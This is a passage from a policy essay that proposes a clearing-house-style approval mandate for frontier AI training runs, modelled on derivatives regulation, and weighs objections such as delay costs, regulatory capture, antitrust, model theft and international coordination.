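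Regulators made uncleared derivatives more expensive through higher capital and margin requirements. A similar approach could work for AI models of moderate risk. A developer might choose between a full assessment and a larger deposit, or lose access to government contracts if it refused both. A commentary in Fortune (2026) proposes a similar arrangement between countries, modeled on the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. Countries that complied would gain market access, and those that did not would face rising costs. As with tradable permits, the regulator would still need the power to refuse the most dangerous runs.

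Developers that work in several countries would need those countries to accept one another's approvals. Mehta suggests a shared format for reports, with each country keeping its own supervisor. The derivatives precedent is discouraging, because the US and EU argued for years over whether margin should cover one day or two, even though both could measure margin precisely. Safety authorities would be arguing over tests whose reliability nobody has established. These authorities could start by accepting each other's test results while still making their own decisions. The G20 is also less willing to lead than it was in 2009. In September 2026 all its members backed an American approach that favours existing regulators over new ones for AI, according to TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026).

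Perhaps the most useful lesson is to build capacity before clearing becomes mandatory. Europe inspected its clearing houses before it forced anyone to use them, and the SEC had to postpone Treasury clearing because firms were not ready. Anthropic wants governments and industry to set standards for independent evaluators and make sure they have money and access to models. If 20 training runs a year each needed ten specialists for three months, evaluators would need roughly 50 specialists with the work spread evenly, or 100 if half the runs arrived in the same quarter. AI developers would want to hire the same people.

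### Objections to an AI clearing mandate

Developers would object first to the delay. Keeping 38,000 H100s idle for 60 days costs about $109 million at $2 an hour, or two thirds of the cost of the 90-day run. A developer can avoid most of this cost by applying while its chips are still running other jobs. Belfield adds that companies plan frontier runs well in advance and already assess the risks, so sharing that work would not be a great burden.

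The right default when the authority misses its own deadline is harder to determine. Letting developers go ahead would allow a government to weaken the system just by hiring too few staff, but if a missed deadline counted as a refusal, the same shortage would halt the industry. A reasonable compromise would be to refuse the very largest runs by default and approve the rest.

A body that can stop any large training run would also be very powerful. Sastry and colleagues observe that shared control can prevent one company from acting recklessly, but also lets any party with a veto block useful work. Mehta worries that the government might use safety reports to spy on developers, demand hidden access to their models or punish companies that had fallen out of favour. Mehta would legally limit how officials could use the reports, let courts review important decisions and make the system expire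 unless legislators renewed it. These safeguards would help, but they depend on courts and legislators willing to resist the government of the day.

Several authorities could share the power to clear AI training and deployment. Derivatives users benefit from a single clearing house because it can net more of their positions against each other, but safety clearance involves no netting. As with IVOs, the government would have to assign authorities to developers so that developers could not pick the most lenient one.

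Spies and competitors would want to steal what these bodies knew. LCH can clear a swap without knowing who the final client is, but a safety authority has to understand the model it is judging. It could reduce the risk of theft by examining models on the developer's premises and taking away only its findings. Mehta would keep model weights, user data and commercially sensitive details out of the reports. Sastry and colleagues also suggest zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method for proving one fact without revealing anything else. Such a proof might establish that a run had stayed within its approved size, but proving that the model was safe is much harder and will take more than cryptography.

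Capture by the largest companies is a more immediate concern. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House's rules for reviewing models were still secret in September, that mainly big companies had seen them, and that open-source developers had largely been left out. A common fund could increase the big companies' advantage. SwapClear requires members to have at least $50 million of net capital, whereas a $4 billion contribution would shut out almost every new AI company. Contributions would have to rise with the risk of a company's models, so that a small developer paid little until it trained something dangerous.

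The fund would also need relief from antitrust law. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of antitrust action may deter AI companies from pooling resources or testing models together, even when this would clearly help. Congress could exempt joint safety work, but five large companies that set the terms of a compulsory fund could use the exemption to keep out a sixth. Clearing members have less opportunity to do this because regulators require clearing houses to admit any firm that meets published standards, and an AI fund would need the same rule.

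Companies with their own data centres could avoid a mandate that applied only to rented chips. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) raised this problem early and suggested that large technology companies might have to monitor and record their own use of AI chips. A safety authority could close this gap by approving the run itself, but a reseller would have to buy the chips before the companies did, which would be especially difficult with Google because it designs its own. Signatures built into the chips would also cover in-house hardware if engineers could make them secure, but a flaw in the mechanism might let an attacker shut down whole data centres.

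Countries outside the system are the hardest to deal with. American and European regulators could impose clearing on much of the world's swap market because foreign banks wanted to trade with American and European firms. But an AI model can do damage in a country where its developer has never sold anything. Belfield would therefore let countries import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified their rules for AI. That would give governments a reason to join, but it would have less effect on countries that can make their own chips.

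Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risks very small would require many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, and so probably an international agreement. Lifland would pause AI research and development and try to negotiate that agreement. Amodei favours a slower pace in the United States but rejects a pause, partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. A clearing mandate that applied only in the United States would use up part of its lead. A 60-day review before each major run would be a modest loss if the lead were two years, and a serious one if it were three months.
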